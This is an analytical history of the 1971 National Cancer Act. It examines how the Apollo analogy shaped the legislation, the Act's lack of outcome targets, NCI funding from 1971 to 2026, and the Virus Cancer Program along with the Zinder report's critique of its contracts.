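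Another senator, Thomas Eagleton, asked what the administration would think of a NASA-style agency if scientists had a comprehensive explanation of cancer. Roger Egeberg, HEW's senior health official, said he might view it more favorably, though he still thought cancer research needed close ties to other fields. So the objection rested partly on the lack of such an explanation, and new discoveries could weaken it.

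The opponents had interests of their own. Kennedy pointed out that medical schools depended heavily on NIH research grants, and Cooper admitted he worried that a new agency would favor contracts over the kind of research the schools did best. This is a reason to be suspicious of Cooper's views on the NIH, but not of his claim about the missing science, which Nixon had accepted in his health message.

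Schmidt answered the next day that "the valid analogy" was with NASA's organization, not its science. A cancer agency, he argued, needed the same independence in planning, management and budgeting. The distinction was reasonable, since slow administration can hold back a program whether or not its science is mature. But the public case for S. 34 relied on the broader comparison. Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, a former defense official on the Panel, closed its testimony by asking the senators to make the bill "our next 'man on the moon.'" Rettig remarks that the Panel could use the analogy where it was persuasive and ignore it where it was questionable.

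The Panel also had a scientific argument. James Holland, a cancer researcher, described advances in molecular biology and 32 drugs that had shown useful activity against cancer. He called it a myth that people studying heart disease were more likely to find the answer to cancer than people studying cancer. In 2016, Casadevall and Fang raised the scientists' objection again, against a later cancer "moonshot", but still expected an intensive effort to produce unplanned breakthroughs despite the missing basic knowledge. The prospect of such breakthroughs is a good reason to spend more on research, but it doesn't help set a date for a cure.

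### What the comparison achieved

In late March, Kennedy's subcommittee seemed unlikely to approve a separate agency. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and the Panel's best-known scientist, had withdrawn his support, and scientific societies were writing to senators in opposition. Then in mid-April the advice columnist Ann Landers devoted a whole column to S. 34. She wrote that many people had asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not find a cure for cancer. She blamed the lack of a national campaign, inadequate research funds and the amount of tax money spent on defense, but did not mention that scientists might not know how to cure the disease.

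By mid-May the Senate had received an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 letters in favor of the bill, and later estimates approached a million. Republican senators who had opposed it were afraid of looking "in favor of cancer" and asked the White House for help. Nixon was also under pressure from his friend Elmer Bobst, a drug company executive on the Panel, who had already urged him to support an independent agency. On May 11 Nixon proposed a cancer program that would stay within the NIH but have a director who reported to him.

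Negotiators then put most of Kennedy's bill under the number of Nixon's, S. 1828. The combined bill provided for a new agency that would officially be inside the NIH but have its own budget and answer to the president. The Senate passed it on July 7 by 79 votes to 1. Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin, who cast the only vote against it, called the agency part of the NIH "in name only".

The House was harder to persuade. Paul Rogers, who chaired its health subcommittee, thought the Senate's plan would damage the NIH, and he wrote a bill that kept the NCI within it. Richardson Preyer, a member of the subcommittee, repeated the scientists' objection to the space comparison. The comparison with Apollo won the NCI special powers, but the final law left it within the NIH instead of creating the separate agency that the campaign's supporters wanted.

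### Whether both sides wanted the same thing

Rettig describes the dispute as one about means. By his account, everyone at the March hearings agreed that cancer deserved a much higher priority, and the main political issue was organization. The participants often described it the same way. Elliot Richardson, the HEW secretary, wrote to Kennedy in April that his department's objectives were "identical in intent" with those of S. 34.

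Some of this agreement was tactical. Rettig reports that many knowledgeable scientists privately doubted that any major opportunity existed in cancer research, but the bill's opponents thought it unwise to say so. People also agreed less about the result than their shared use of the word "conquest" suggested.

| Source | Stated aim | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rooney's draft resolution, March 1970 | Deliver people in all countries from cancer | By 1976 |
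| Yarborough's request to the Panel, March 1970 | Cures for the major forms | By 1976 |
| The Panel, December 1970 | Conquer cancer and eliminate it as a major disease | As early as possible |
| David, February 1971 | Effective treatment and, he hoped, prevention | Perhaps 10, 20 or 50 years |
| Farber, March 1971 | Vast inroads, then eventual control | Inroads in a relatively short period |

The administration did not share the goal stated in the resolution. David's time scale was incompatible with the 1976 date, and even Farber did not promise the senators that cancer would be gone by then. According to Rettig's account, when Schmidt cited the resolution at the hearings, he mentioned the national crusade but not its date.

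The choice of approach also depended on the goal people had in mind. Farber testified that doctors could raise the cure rate from one-third of patients to one-half if everyone received the care already available at the best centers. With a deadline, that would have been a good outcome target, and a central agency with a detailed plan might have been well suited to meeting it. Finding cures for the other half was a research problem, for which the scientists had good reason to prefer grants and close ties to the rest of biology. The two sides called both tasks the conquest of cancer, so they could argue about the NIH without deciding which task they were organizing for.

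By 1977, Schmidt was more cautious about how long the work would take. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* reports that he described the cancer program that year as a vast undertaking that needed patience and steady support. In 1971, the two sides had really agreed only that the country should spend more on cancer research. Rooney's draft had also asked for more spending, which was the one part of his crusade that Congress could carry out by itself.

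## What the National Cancer Act and its first plan required

The stated purpose of *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, which Nixon signed that December, was "to enlarge the authorities" of the NCI and the NIH "in order to advance the national effort against cancer". Congress achieved the first part of that purpose by passing the Act. The Act set no target death rate or completion date, and it does not contain the words "cure" or "conquest".

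Congress came closest to describing a result in its finding that new scientific leads might bring forward the day when doctors had "more adequate preventive and therapeutic capabilities". In other findings, Congress repeated what the NIH's defenders had argued at the hearings, that the understanding of cancer had come from advances across the biomedical sciences and that an effective attack should use all the resources of the NIH.

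Earlier wording was bolder. When the Senate set up its National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer in April 1970, it asked about the prospects for the "treatment, cure and elimination of cancer". Yarborough's bill that December proposed a program for "the conquest of the world's most dreaded disease", according to the National Cancer Institute's *1973 Fact Book*. The consultants' phrase, conquest "at the earliest possible time", was no easier to test than the final wording, since even a program that took eighty years could be said to have met it.

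Public descriptions of the Act promised more than the law did. When Nixon signed it, he said it would let him "take personal command of the Federal effort to conquer cancer", according to The Cancer Letter's *The President's Cancer Panel*. He gained the power to appoint the NCI's director, but the director still reported to the head of the NIH on everything except the budget. In 1973 Time magazine described the Act as authorizing a program "to wipe out cancer through a coordinated attack".

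### What outsiders could check

Much of the Act was specific, and outsiders could check whether the government had complied.

| Subject | What Congress specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $420 million, $530 million and $640 million for fiscal years 1972 to 1974 | What the money should achieve |
| Centers | Fifteen new centers for clinical research, training and demonstrating advanced care | How much patients should benefit |
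| Budget | A yearly request from the NCI's director straight to the President | How to tell whether earlier budgets had worked |
| President's Cancer Panel | Three members, at least twelve meetings a year, public transcripts | How to judge the program's "efficacy" |
| National Cancer Advisory Board | Twenty-three members, at least four meetings a year, a report by each January 31 | Which objectives to measure progress against |
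| Director's report | A yearly account of the program and a plan for the next five years | What the program should have achieved by then |

The sums were ceilings, and Congress still had to vote the money each year. The direct budget request, later known as the bypass budget, preserved some of the independence the campaign's supporters had wanted. The HEW secretary, the NIH director and the Advisory Board could comment on the request but could not change it.

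These are input targets and rules of procedure, and meeting them can mean little. For example, the NCI could add a comprehensive center to the count by recognizing an existing institution. The President's Cancer Panel (1974) explained that the new centers had developed at institutions that were already studying and treating cancer with NCI support, and it described the government's role as "recognition" of centers, not "creation".

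In early 1976, the General Accounting Office reported on the first 17 comprehensive centers. As Rettig recounts, it found that the centers were poorly spread across the country and had not become focal points for demonstrating the latest methods of prevention and care. Congress had wanted the centers partly for such demonstrations, so counting the centers could not show whether they were doing what Congress intended.

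### Reporting on objectives nobody had stated

Congress told the Advisory Board to report each year on the program's progress "toward the accomplishment of its objectives", but it never listed those objectives. It also told the President to review administrative procedures so that the program could achieve them as quickly as possible.

The President's Cancer Panel had a similar difficulty. Its members had to tell the President immediately about "delays or blockages in rapid execution of the Program". They could recognize a stalled contract or an unfilled post, the kind of bureaucratic delay that Schmidt had complained about in 1970. But the law gave them no standard for judging the research, and they could not say whether the program was late because it had no goal with a schedule.

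The program's evaluators also came to run it. Congress created the President's Cancer Panel late in the negotiations, without hearings, as a compromise over who should have access to the President. Schmidt, one of the strongest opponents of creating the panel, became its first chairman. According to Rettig, he helped select the first members of the Advisory Board and acted as their agent in firing Carl Baker, the NCI's director. Frank Rauscher, a virologist, replaced Baker in May 1972. Rettig likens the Board to a company's board of directors and the three-member panel to its executive committee, and says Schmidt dominated both.

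This arrangement had advantages, since Schmidt questioned the NCI's staff constantly and they had to explain and defend their work more often than before. But the person who effectively led the program now also evaluated it each year. Rettig calls the yearly reports by the director, the Board and the panel "superficial". More independent evaluators would still have had no stated objectives to judge the program against, but they would have had less reason to tolerate the omission.

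The problem continued after Schmidt. *The US President's Cancer Panel* (Paradis, Chao and colleagues, 2023) reports that past panels have called for an evaluation of the national program to clarify its mission and identify who is accountable.

### How the NCI wrote its own objectives

Baker began work on a plan before the Act passed because he expected Congress to require one. Between October 1971 and March 1972, about 250 scientists met in forty panels to decide what research the country needed. Rettig thinks it must have been the largest planning effort ever in biomedical research.

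The NCI's staff first set the program's goal, which was to develop the means "to reduce the incidence, morbidity, and mortality of cancer in humans". This was an improvement on "conquest", since statisticians can count cases and deaths. But the staff did not say how large the reductions should be or when they should happen. They also promised only to develop the means, so the NCI could have said it had met the goal even if researchers had invented an effective vaccine that hardly anyone received.

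By 1975 Rauscher, the NCI's director, was presenting a slightly stronger version, the "development and application" of such means, as the goal of the Act itself, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*. The Act had no goal, and the NCI had written this one itself.

The goal had seven objectives under it, which The Cancer Letter's *Schmidt And His Panel Tell The President What's Wrong* reprinted in 1974. Each began "Develop the means to". Four concerned prevention, from weakening the effect of cancer-causing agents to stopping precancerous cells from becoming cancers. The others covered the assessment of risk and disease, treatment, and rehabilitation. The treatment objective was to "cure cancers and to retard the progress of cancers not cured", which the NCI's fact book shortened to curing as many patients as possible. Neither version specified a cure rate, so any rate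 was compatible with both.

The planners divided the objectives into 35 approaches, then into smaller elements and project areas. Their work filled seven volumes, one for each objective. The volume on the fourth objective, the National Cancer Institute's *National cancer program* (1974), is 239 pages long. A digest and a two-part strategic plan followed. The NCI issued an operational plan in August 1974. That November, President Gerald Ford sent Congress the five-year plan and the report on 1973 with his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Annual Report on the National Cancer Program* (1974).

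The President's Cancer Panel (1973) praised the plan as "a total inventory of scientific areas to be covered", which would keep promising leads from being overlooked. This is a reasonable use for a research plan, but an inventory of cancer research tends to grow as scientists learn more, unlike NASA's list of tasks for a moon landing. When planners met in early 1974 to update their inventory, they added eleven project areas under a single approach, altering people's metabolism so that cancer would develop more slowly. The additions may have been good science, but nobody could tell from them how much work was left.

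The White House had meanwhile asked for an outside review of the plan. The Institute of Medicine, a new advisory body within the National Academy of Sciences, gave the job to a committee under Lewis Thomas, a cancer researcher and medical school dean. In late 1972 the committee generally praised the plan but warned against suggesting that anyone could program a cure like a trip to the moon, according to *The Institute of Medicine Begins Operations*, a National Academies Press history. The committee wrote that the plan gave the impression in places that the important ideas were already in hand, and that it "fails to allow for the surprises that must surely lie ahead".

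In practice the plan constrained very little. Rettig reports that it helped the NCI explain its work to Congress and the public and gave the institute some general direction, but hardly affected the daily management of its programs. Schmidt and Rauscher only mildly supported it as a management tool, and Baker, who had started it, had left. When scientists worried that administrators would try to schedule discoveries, the President's Cancer Panel assured them in 1974 that the plan left room for a great deal of "unplanned, untargeted, undirected" research.

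The managers were probably right not to follow the plan closely, because people knew so little about the causes of cancer. But this meant that Congress, which had required the five-year plan, could not use it to judge how the program was going.

### Schmidt's warning to the President

In January 1973 Schmidt sent Nixon the panel's first annual evaluation. He wrote that one of the panel's greatest concerns was the risk of "inordinately high expectations" in Congress and among the public. They must not think of the program as "comparable to a moon shot or an atom bomb program", since it was not a crash effort to apply existing basic science. Cancer was many diseases, and a single cure was unlikely. A year later the panel added that it was still far from able to put "either a date or a price tag" on the conquest of cancer.

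The 1974 report also claimed that no one in authority confused the program with the Manhattan Project or the space program, although Nixon had compared it to both in 1971. In his 1973 letter, Schmidt blamed the media, and sometimes scientists, for encouraging hopes of a total breakthrough, but did not mention the campaigners or the President.

The warning was probably sincere. It was correct, and the Thomas committee had just said much the same. In 1971 Schmidt had already limited the comparison to NASA's organization, so he was not simply reversing himself. He may also have learned from the job. A former NIH official told Rettig that Schmidt "started as a narrow partisan and has become a broad generalist".

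But the warning also protected the program. Schmidt gave it after the law had passed and three years before the 1976 date in Rooney's resolution. In the same letter he told Nixon that the current budget fell short of what several critical programs needed, and that the panel would ask for more. He also measured success by an easier standard. He recalled that Nixon had directed the panel to help give Americans the best cancer research program that the country's medicine and science could produce, and he believed that "good progress has been made toward that goal". The program could meet this standard by doing excellent research, whether or not fewer people died.

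So the warning was probably both candid and self-protective. The letter would have done more for accountability if Schmidt had replaced the moon landing with a smaller target that people could check. He could have based one on many doctors' estimate, similar to Farber's in 1971, that existing knowledge could cure at least half of all patients. But he cited that estimate only to explain why the Advisory Board disagreed about how much to spend on basic research.

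### The case for building capacity

The best defense of the Act is that Congress should not promise research results when nobody knows how to get them, but can provide the money, laboratories and trained scientists to find out what is possible. The President's Cancer Panel (1975) made this argument officially. Schmidt conceded to critics that cancer research lacked the fundamental science behind the Manhattan Project and the space program. He wrote that this was why over half of the NCI's resources went to fundamental research.

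Schmidt's example was polio. Once scientists knew that only three viruses caused the disease and could grow them in tissue culture, he thought a vaccine was inevitable. Researchers still had to develop it, test it on animals and people, and get it to the public, but each step followed from the one before. Scientists had not reached that point for most cancers. He warned that applied research without that scientific base was likely to be "wasteful and unproductive".

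If he was right, a target death rate set in 1971 would have been a guess. Managers under pressure to reach it might have spent heavily on treatments and vaccines before anyone understood the diseases well enough. This is a strong argument against promising to cure cancer by a set date.

This argument is weaker against setting any targets for results at all, because much more was known about some cancers. By 1973, children with acute lymphocytic leukemia had a good chance of survival if they received the right treatment from the start. The remaining task was mainly to get these children that treatment, and the NCI began an extensive education program to do so. In 1975 Schmidt reported that "a much higher percentage" of them were getting the best treatment, but he gave no figure. The NCI could have set a target for that percentage without waiting for a discovery.

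Congress could have set a target for the cancer control program, which the Act revived to spread good methods of prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Rettig treats the promised rise in five-year survival, to one patient in two, as the test of the program's success, but Congress wrote neither the figure nor a date into the law. The omission is partly excusable, because doctors disagreed about which treatments were best and the NCI did not run the hospitals where most patients went. These difficulties are a reason to begin with a narrow target, such as the one for childhood leukemia, where doctors agreed on what worked.

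Rettig also objects to judging the program by capacity alone. Its supporters had won special powers for the NCI partly by complaining that the NIH cared more about research than cures, and they had told Congress that major advances were close. He concludes that the public could fairly expect fewer cases and deaths. This is a persuasive argument for holding the program accountable for those results, but the supporters' promises are not evidence that scientists could have achieved them.

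Rettig proposed that Congress plan a detailed, critical review at the end of the program's first ten years. The review would need a fixed date and reviewers independent enough to report bad news, but the program would not need a defined endpoint. Congress already had more frequent chances to review the program, because the Act authorized money only through June 1974 and members had to renew it, but Rettig found their reauthorization hearings and reports "very cursory and uncritical".

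## What happened to the money

The Panel of Consultants did set one target that outsiders could check. It wanted the NCI's yearly budget, about $180 million in 1970, to reach between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal year 1976. Congress appropriated $762 million for that year, 95 percent of the lower figure, and more than $800 million the next year. Rooney's resolution had also set 1976 as the year for conquering cancer, which did not happen. The government could nearly meet the panel's target without a cure because the target covered only spending.

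Rettig gives the sums that Congress authorized and the sums it then appropriated. The last column adjusts the appropriations for consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Appropriated, in 1971 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 233 | 233 |
| 1972 | 420 | 379 | 370 |
| 1973 | 530 | 492 | 450 |
| 1974 | 640 | 527 | 430 |
| 1975 | 804 | 692 | 520 |
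| 1976 | 899 | 762 | 540 |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 815 | 540 |

Congress voted a further $154 million for the three months between fiscal years 1976 and 1977, because the government was moving the start of its fiscal year from July to October. The National Cancer Institute's *Historical Budget Information* lists a higher appropriation for 1974, $551 million, but matches Rettig's figures for 1973 and for 1975 to 1977.

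The NCI's budget was 3.5 times as large in 1977 as in 1971. Consumer prices rose by about half over the same period, so the institute could buy about 2.3 times as much. The increase from 1976 to 1977 only kept up with inflation.

Adjusting for inflation also puts funding further below the Panel's target. Prices rose by almost half between 1970, when the Panel reported, and 1976, so the $762 million was worth about $520 million in 1970 dollars, or two-thirds of the Panel's lower figure. Congress also appropriated a shrinking share of the money it had authorized, from 93 percent in 1973 to 76 percent in 1977.

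### What the other institutes received

In 1971, supporters of the cancer campaign told Congress that the money should not come at the expense of other medical research. Over the next five years, the NCI received just over half of all the new money for the NIH's research institutes, and its share of their combined budget rose from 20 percent to 35 percent. The heart institute kept its share, but the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which paid for much of the country's basic biology, did not. Its budget grew by 17 percent while prices rose by about 40 percent.

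*National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response from Schmidt*, a June 1974 article in The Cancer Letter, reported on an NBC special in which the Nobel laureate Arthur Kornberg said the government had diverted funds from basic research to cancer. Sol Spiegelman, a former member of the National Cancer Advisory Board, warned that "Cancer research cannot flourish in the midst of a biological desert."

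They were speaking at a particularly bad time for the institutes other than the NCI, whose combined budget fell slightly between 1973 and 1974, from $1,221 million to $1,218 million, while prices rose by about a tenth. By 1976 that budget had recovered to about 8 percent above its 1971 level after inflation. So basic biology outside the NCI lost funding, but the rest of the NIH as a whole did not.

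It is harder to say whether the cancer program caused the losses, because nobody knows what Congress would have given the other institutes without it. Schmidt conceded that once the cuts had been made, it was difficult to prove that the cancer program was not responsible. Rettig points to the bypass budget, which meant that no official below the White House budget office could weigh cancer research against other research. In the spring of 1976, a senator proposed abolishing the bypass budget, but the Senate refused.

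Schmidt's main defense was that the NCI paid for basic research itself. Its spending on research grants had tripled, from $72 million in 1970 to almost $218 million in 1974, which was more than its entire budget in any year before 1971. This was a good answer to the charge that the campaign had abandoned basic science, but it did not satisfy Harold Amos, a Harvard scientist on the Advisory Board. He said that "a person with a pure idea" was less likely to get a good review and funding than before 1971. If he was right, the NCI was paying for more basic research but a narrower range of it.

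James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, complained in 1975 that there were "piles of soft money" for people willing to show "perpetual enthusiasm" about curing cancer, according to an Undark essay by Grazia De Michele and Caitjan Gainty. Soft money is funding that a researcher must win repeatedly, such as a grant that lasts a few years. Watson also called most cancer research an "intellectual graveyard".

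Watson's complaint describes a real risk. When a program has no defined end point, a scientist who sounds hopeful may have an advantage over one who admits that an approach has failed. But Watson was giving an opinion, and Schmidt said in 1974 that the NCI was funding only slightly more than half of the grant applications that NIH reviewers had approved.

### Fifty years of requests

The NCI's director has usually asked for more than Congress gave. The National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President’s Budget, and Enacted Appropriations* lists the sums since 1976. "Professional judgment budget" is the official name for the bypass budget. The table below shows selected years, again adjusted for consumer prices. The adjustment for 2026 assumes 3 percent inflation.

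| Fiscal year | Bypass request ($ billion) | Appropriation ($ billion) | Share of request | Appropriation, in 2025 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 0.23 | – | 1.9 |
| 1977 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 1983 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 83% | 3.2 |
| 1995 | 3.60 | 2.14 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 2004 | 5.99 | 4.77 | 80% | 8.1 |
| 2015 | None issued | 4.95 | – | 6.7 |
| 2020 | 6.52 | 6.44 | 99% | 8.0 |
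| 2026 | 11.47 | 7.35 | 64% | 7.1 |

After inflation, the NCI's budget is nearly four times what it was in 1971, but it did not grow steadily. Between 1977 and 1983 it lost about a quarter of its purchasing power. Congress kept it at just under $1 billion for three years in a row while prices rose quickly. The fastest later growth came between 1998 and 2003, when Congress was doubling the budget of the whole NIH rather than favoring cancer research. Adjusted for inflation, the NCI's budget peaked in 2004 and was about 12 percent lower in 2026.

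Larger requests have not reliably led to larger appropriations. The NCI director's bypass request rose by half between 2022 and 2025, from $7.6 billion to $11.5 billion, while the appropriation rose by less than 5 percent. Congress has given the NCI more than its director requested for a twelve-month year only twice, in 1984 and 2017, and the 2017 sum included $300 million for the Cancer Moonshot, a later research initiative.

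The request shows how much the director thinks the institute could use, but not how much would be enough, because nobody has defined what the money must accomplish. NASA had a defined goal, so its managers could argue about whether a smaller budget would delay the moon landing.

In 35 of the 50 fiscal years from 1977 to 2026, Congress appropriated more for the NCI than the president had proposed. The appropriation figures slightly overstate what the institute received because they leave out later reductions. In 2013, for example, automatic spending cuts took back about $255 million, or 5 percent.

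### The cuts proposed for 2026 and 2027

For fiscal year 2026, President Donald Trump proposed cutting the NCI's budget by 37 percent, to $4.53 billion, as part of a 40 percent cut to the NIH. In July 2025 the Senate's appropriations committee instead voted 26 to 3 for a bill that would raise the NIH's budget by $400 million, as Axios (2025) reported. The final bill became law on February 3, 2026, according to ACT for NIH (2026), a group that lobbies for medical research. It gave the NCI $7.35 billion, an increase of $128 million, which was probably a little less than inflation.

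Trump's next request would cut the NIH's budget by 12.8 percent and reduce funding for every institute except the NCI, which would gain $9 million, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee rejected the overall cut but also favored cancer. Its bill would give the NCI another $110 million while raising the NIH's total budget by only $100 million, according to the committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The rest of the NIH would therefore lose about $10 million, partly because $226 million in separate funding for brain research and precision medicine would end.

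The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 16. Congress had not settled the funding by early December, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11, according to a newsletter from AACI (2026), the association of North American cancer centers. Even a signed appropriation may not be final. The Cancer Letter's *Trump targets HHS in $810M appropriations clawback* (2026) reported in October that Trump had moved to cancel $810 million that Congress had already approved, with the health department as a target.

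### Apollo's budget and the NCI's

NASA's budget rose much faster than the NCI's and then fell. Congress gave the agency less than $1 billion for fiscal year 1961 and about $5.3 billion for 1965. Its budget had fallen to about $4 billion by 1969, the year of the moon landing, and was down to $3.3 billion by 1972.

NASA's spending began to fall several years before the Moon landing, so the landing can't have caused the decline. Spending was highest while NASA was developing the rockets and spacecraft and building the sites to test and launch them, and NASA could stop paying for this work once it was done. The NCI's managers had no reason to expect a peak in spending, because their inventory of research was open-ended.

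The two programs have cost similar amounts. In 2025 dollars, Apollo cost roughly $250 billion, nearly all of it spent in a little over a decade, and Congress appropriated roughly $310 billion for the NCI between 1972 and 2025. Congress could have ended the cancer program at any time, but no event required it to consider doing so.

However, the NCI is an institution, so it is fairer to compare it with NASA than with Apollo, which was a project. A completion criterion can end a project without ending the agency that runs it, and NASA continued after the moon landing. Its 2026 budget is $24.4 billion, less than half its 1965 budget after inflation.

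### Whether vagueness protected the money

Nobody could say when the NCI had finished, which is one explanation for its long life. But the other NIH institutes had equally open-ended goals, so a vague goal can't explain why cancer did better than other fields. Between 1971 and 1976, Congress let the general medical sciences institute lose about a sixth of its purchasing power while the NCI's more than doubled. Half a century later, Trump proposed to cut every institute but the NCI.

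Fear of cancer explains more of that difference. Rettig lists seven members of Congress from the 1970s, including Edward Kennedy and Hubert Humphrey, who had been ill with cancer or had a close relative with it. The wives of President Ford and Vice President Rockefeller had both had breast cancer. Politicians could gain by supporting the program and expected to suffer for criticizing it. But fear does not explain the timing. People were presumably still afraid of cancer in 1983, when the budget had lost a quarter of its value.

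Lobbying fits the timing better, at least at the start, because the budget grew fastest just after Mary Lasker's campaign. The cancer lobby is still active. The Cancer Letter's *ACS CAN urges lawmakers to increase NCI funding in next appropriations bill* (2026) describes a request to congressional leaders by ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's political arm. ACS CAN also lists the increase for 2026 among its "landmark federal wins", but a lobby's own account of its success is weak evidence, and Congress also raised the NIH budget as a whole that year.

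The money is also spread widely. By 1974 the NCI was funding 2,019 research grants at 367 institutions. *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), published by Fred Hutch, a Seattle cancer center that was among the first fifteen the Act supported, describes how federal money began to flow to these centers. Today the Association of American Cancer Institutes (AACI) represents more than 100 centers. Members of Congress from both parties therefore have hospitals and universities in their states and districts that a cut would hurt. But Apollo also had contractors across the country, and they did not prevent its decline.

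The most important difference between the two programs may be that nobody needed to pay for the first moon landing again once astronauts had walked on the moon, while cancer was still killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year in 1977. Even a cancer program that had met a precise outcome target could have asked for more money on the same grounds.

The program's vague goals probably spared it a judgment on whether it had succeeded. If the National Cancer Act had promised a cure by 1976, Congress would have had to decide that year what to do about the failure. Instead, Congress raised the NCI's appropriation by 7 percent and, in mid-1977, renewed the program for another year. An aide to Paul Rogers, the congressman who had kept the NCI inside the NIH, told Rettig that "Cancer is carved in stone."

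The program survived, but inflation cut what its budget could buy by about a quarter over the next six years, without Congress having to conclude that the program had failed.

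## The Virus Cancer Program and its search for a vaccine

One part of the cancer campaign aimed at a definite product. From 1964 to 1978 the NCI ran a program, eventually called the Virus Cancer Program, to find the viruses that cause cancer in people and develop vaccines against them. Doctors could have judged whether a vaccine worked by comparing cancer rates among people who had and had not received it, though they might have had to wait years for the answer.

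The program's budget grew from $10 million at the start to $36 million by fiscal year 1971, according to Wade's Science article *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971). In 1972 its contracts came to $42 million, about 11 percent of what Congress appropriated for the NCI. In *A Contagious Cause*, a history of the search, Scheffler (2019) estimates that the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer virus research over fifteen years. That total probably includes much work outside the program, because the program's contracts peaked at about $44 million a year, and fifteen years at that level would come to only about $4 billion in 2017 dollars.

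### Why a vaccine seemed possible

In 1911 Peyton Rous, of the Rockefeller Institute in New York, showed that a virus could cause tumors in chickens. Few cancer researchers took much interest until 1953, when other scientists confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that cell-free extracts of leukemic mouse tissue could cause leukemia in other mice. More discoveries followed, including a mouse virus that produced 23 types of tumor in hamsters. Carl Baker, who helped plan the program before he became the NCI's director, recalls in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that these discoveries excited researchers, who began to think viruses might cause some human cancers and vaccines might prevent them.

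The success of the polio vaccine made the idea of a cancer vaccine more attractive. Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that it came much sooner than most experts had predicted, and that NCI staff working on cancer viruses talked about it all the time. It also freed many polio virologists to work on something else. But they had known that a virus caused polio, and nobody had established that any virus caused cancer in people.

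Scheffler could find neither a discovery nor a scientific consensus that had justified the program. He compares it to a moonshot aimed at a planet whose existence was still in dispute. Many doctors doubted that viruses caused human cancer because they did not see patients catching cancer from one another. The theory would also be hard to prove, since scientists could not inject people with a suspected cancer virus. The best human evidence was an association between the Epstein-Barr virus and Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer found in Africa. Wade says the NCI launched the program largely because of this evidence.

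Baker told the doubters that cancer was killing too many people for the country to wait until scientists agreed. He argued that the NCI should prepare for every stage at once, from finding a virus to mass-producing a vaccine. This was a serious argument, and the Manhattan Project had also built factories before its scientists settled the design of the bomb. But those scientists had already produced a chain reaction, while the NCI did not yet know whether the viruses it was preparing to make vaccines against existed.

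### Planning a discovery

In 1962 the NCI set up a Human Cancer Virus Task Force. The institute's director, Kenneth Endicott, expected such groups to finish within three to five years. One question in a memorandum for the first meeting was why the results of research on human cancer viruses had so far been "so meager". One member, Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute, thought it might be a mistake to suggest that there was "a satisfactory systematic approach for discovering things presently unknown". He argued that scientific advances had historically come from individual effort.

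In an oral history excerpted by The Cancer Letter, Baker recalled that after Congress had appropriated the first $10 million, Endicott asked him and his colleague Lou Carrese for a plan to spend it. They wrote the plan in three weeks with Frank Rauscher, who later succeeded Baker.

Carrese and Baker described their planning method in *The Convergence Technique* (1967). Planners drew flow charts that put the program's parts and individual projects in the order the research logically required. They then used a matrix to relate the research to the staff, materials, equipment and money it would need. For human leukemia, the task force had already worked out a basic order in 1963. Researchers had to detect a candidate virus, grow it in the laboratory, prove that it could cause tumors, and show that it caused the human disease. They had no basis for starting the last two steps until they had completed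 the first two.

Carrese and Baker avoided giving each project a precise completion date, because research was too uncertain. This was sensible, but it meant nobody could use the charts to tell whether the program was late. NASA's managers, by contrast, had been able to foresee delays to the moon landing.

The NCI also never stated what result would count as failure for the program. In 1963 the task force's chairman, Ray Bryan, reported that failure to find a leukemia virus within a few years, despite a substantial effort, would "not conclusively prove" that none existed, but would call for a reevaluation. He was right that a failed search could not rule out a virus, but the NCI never said how long the search should last, or how many negative results should lead it to spend the money on something else.

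### Who reviewed the contracts

The NIH paid for most of its research through grants, which outside scientists reviewed. The Virus Cancer Program used contracts because its managers wanted to coordinate the work. Contracts were well suited to supplying the large, reliable stocks of viruses, antibodies and cell cultures that researchers needed. An early check had found that one in four cultures was contaminated. But the program also used contracts for basic research that grants normally supported.

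Wade found that six of the nine members of the panel that reviewed contracts for Robert Huebner, one of the program's leaders, held contracts from the program themselves, five of them from Huebner's own section. Two others worked for the NCI, and only one member was independent of both. According to members of one review panel, an abstention counted as a vote in favor, and anyone who voted against a contract had to explain why in writing. Most of the scientists who criticized the program to Wade would not let him use their names, and many said they were afraid of losing funds.

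In 1971 three contract teams each announced that they had found a probable human cancer virus. Scientists in a rival part of the program soon concluded that the first team's virus was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, although later tests made this less certain. The second team, which belonged to that rival part, had obtained its virus by growing human cancer cells in cats, and scientists on the other side called it a cat virus. None of the three viruses became an established cause of human cancer.

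### The Zinder report

In 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board asked a committee under the molecular biologist Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarized its conclusions the following March. The committee accepted that there was good scientific reason to study viruses intensively, and thought it "probable" that they caused some human cancers. It did not object to how much the NCI spent on virology.

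The report's main complaint was about who received the money. In 1972 the program distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while the NCI's other virology grants came to $7 million. The people who reviewed contracts generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 they often sat on the committee that reviewed their own. The report blamed almost automatic renewals for some of the poor research. It also found that the program's targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so that the program seemed to have become an end in itself.

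The committee also thought that the program had tried to develop a vaccine too early, and had wrongly assumed that scientists already knew enough about tumor viruses to control virus-induced cancers within a fairly short time. In its June 1974 reply, reproduced by the Cancer History Project, the NCI acknowledged this criticism but answered that it had never expected a quick solution. It also defended the program's contribution to basic science by citing the 1,183 publications that contractors had produced in a year, although this figure showed how active they were and not whether they were any closer to a vaccine.

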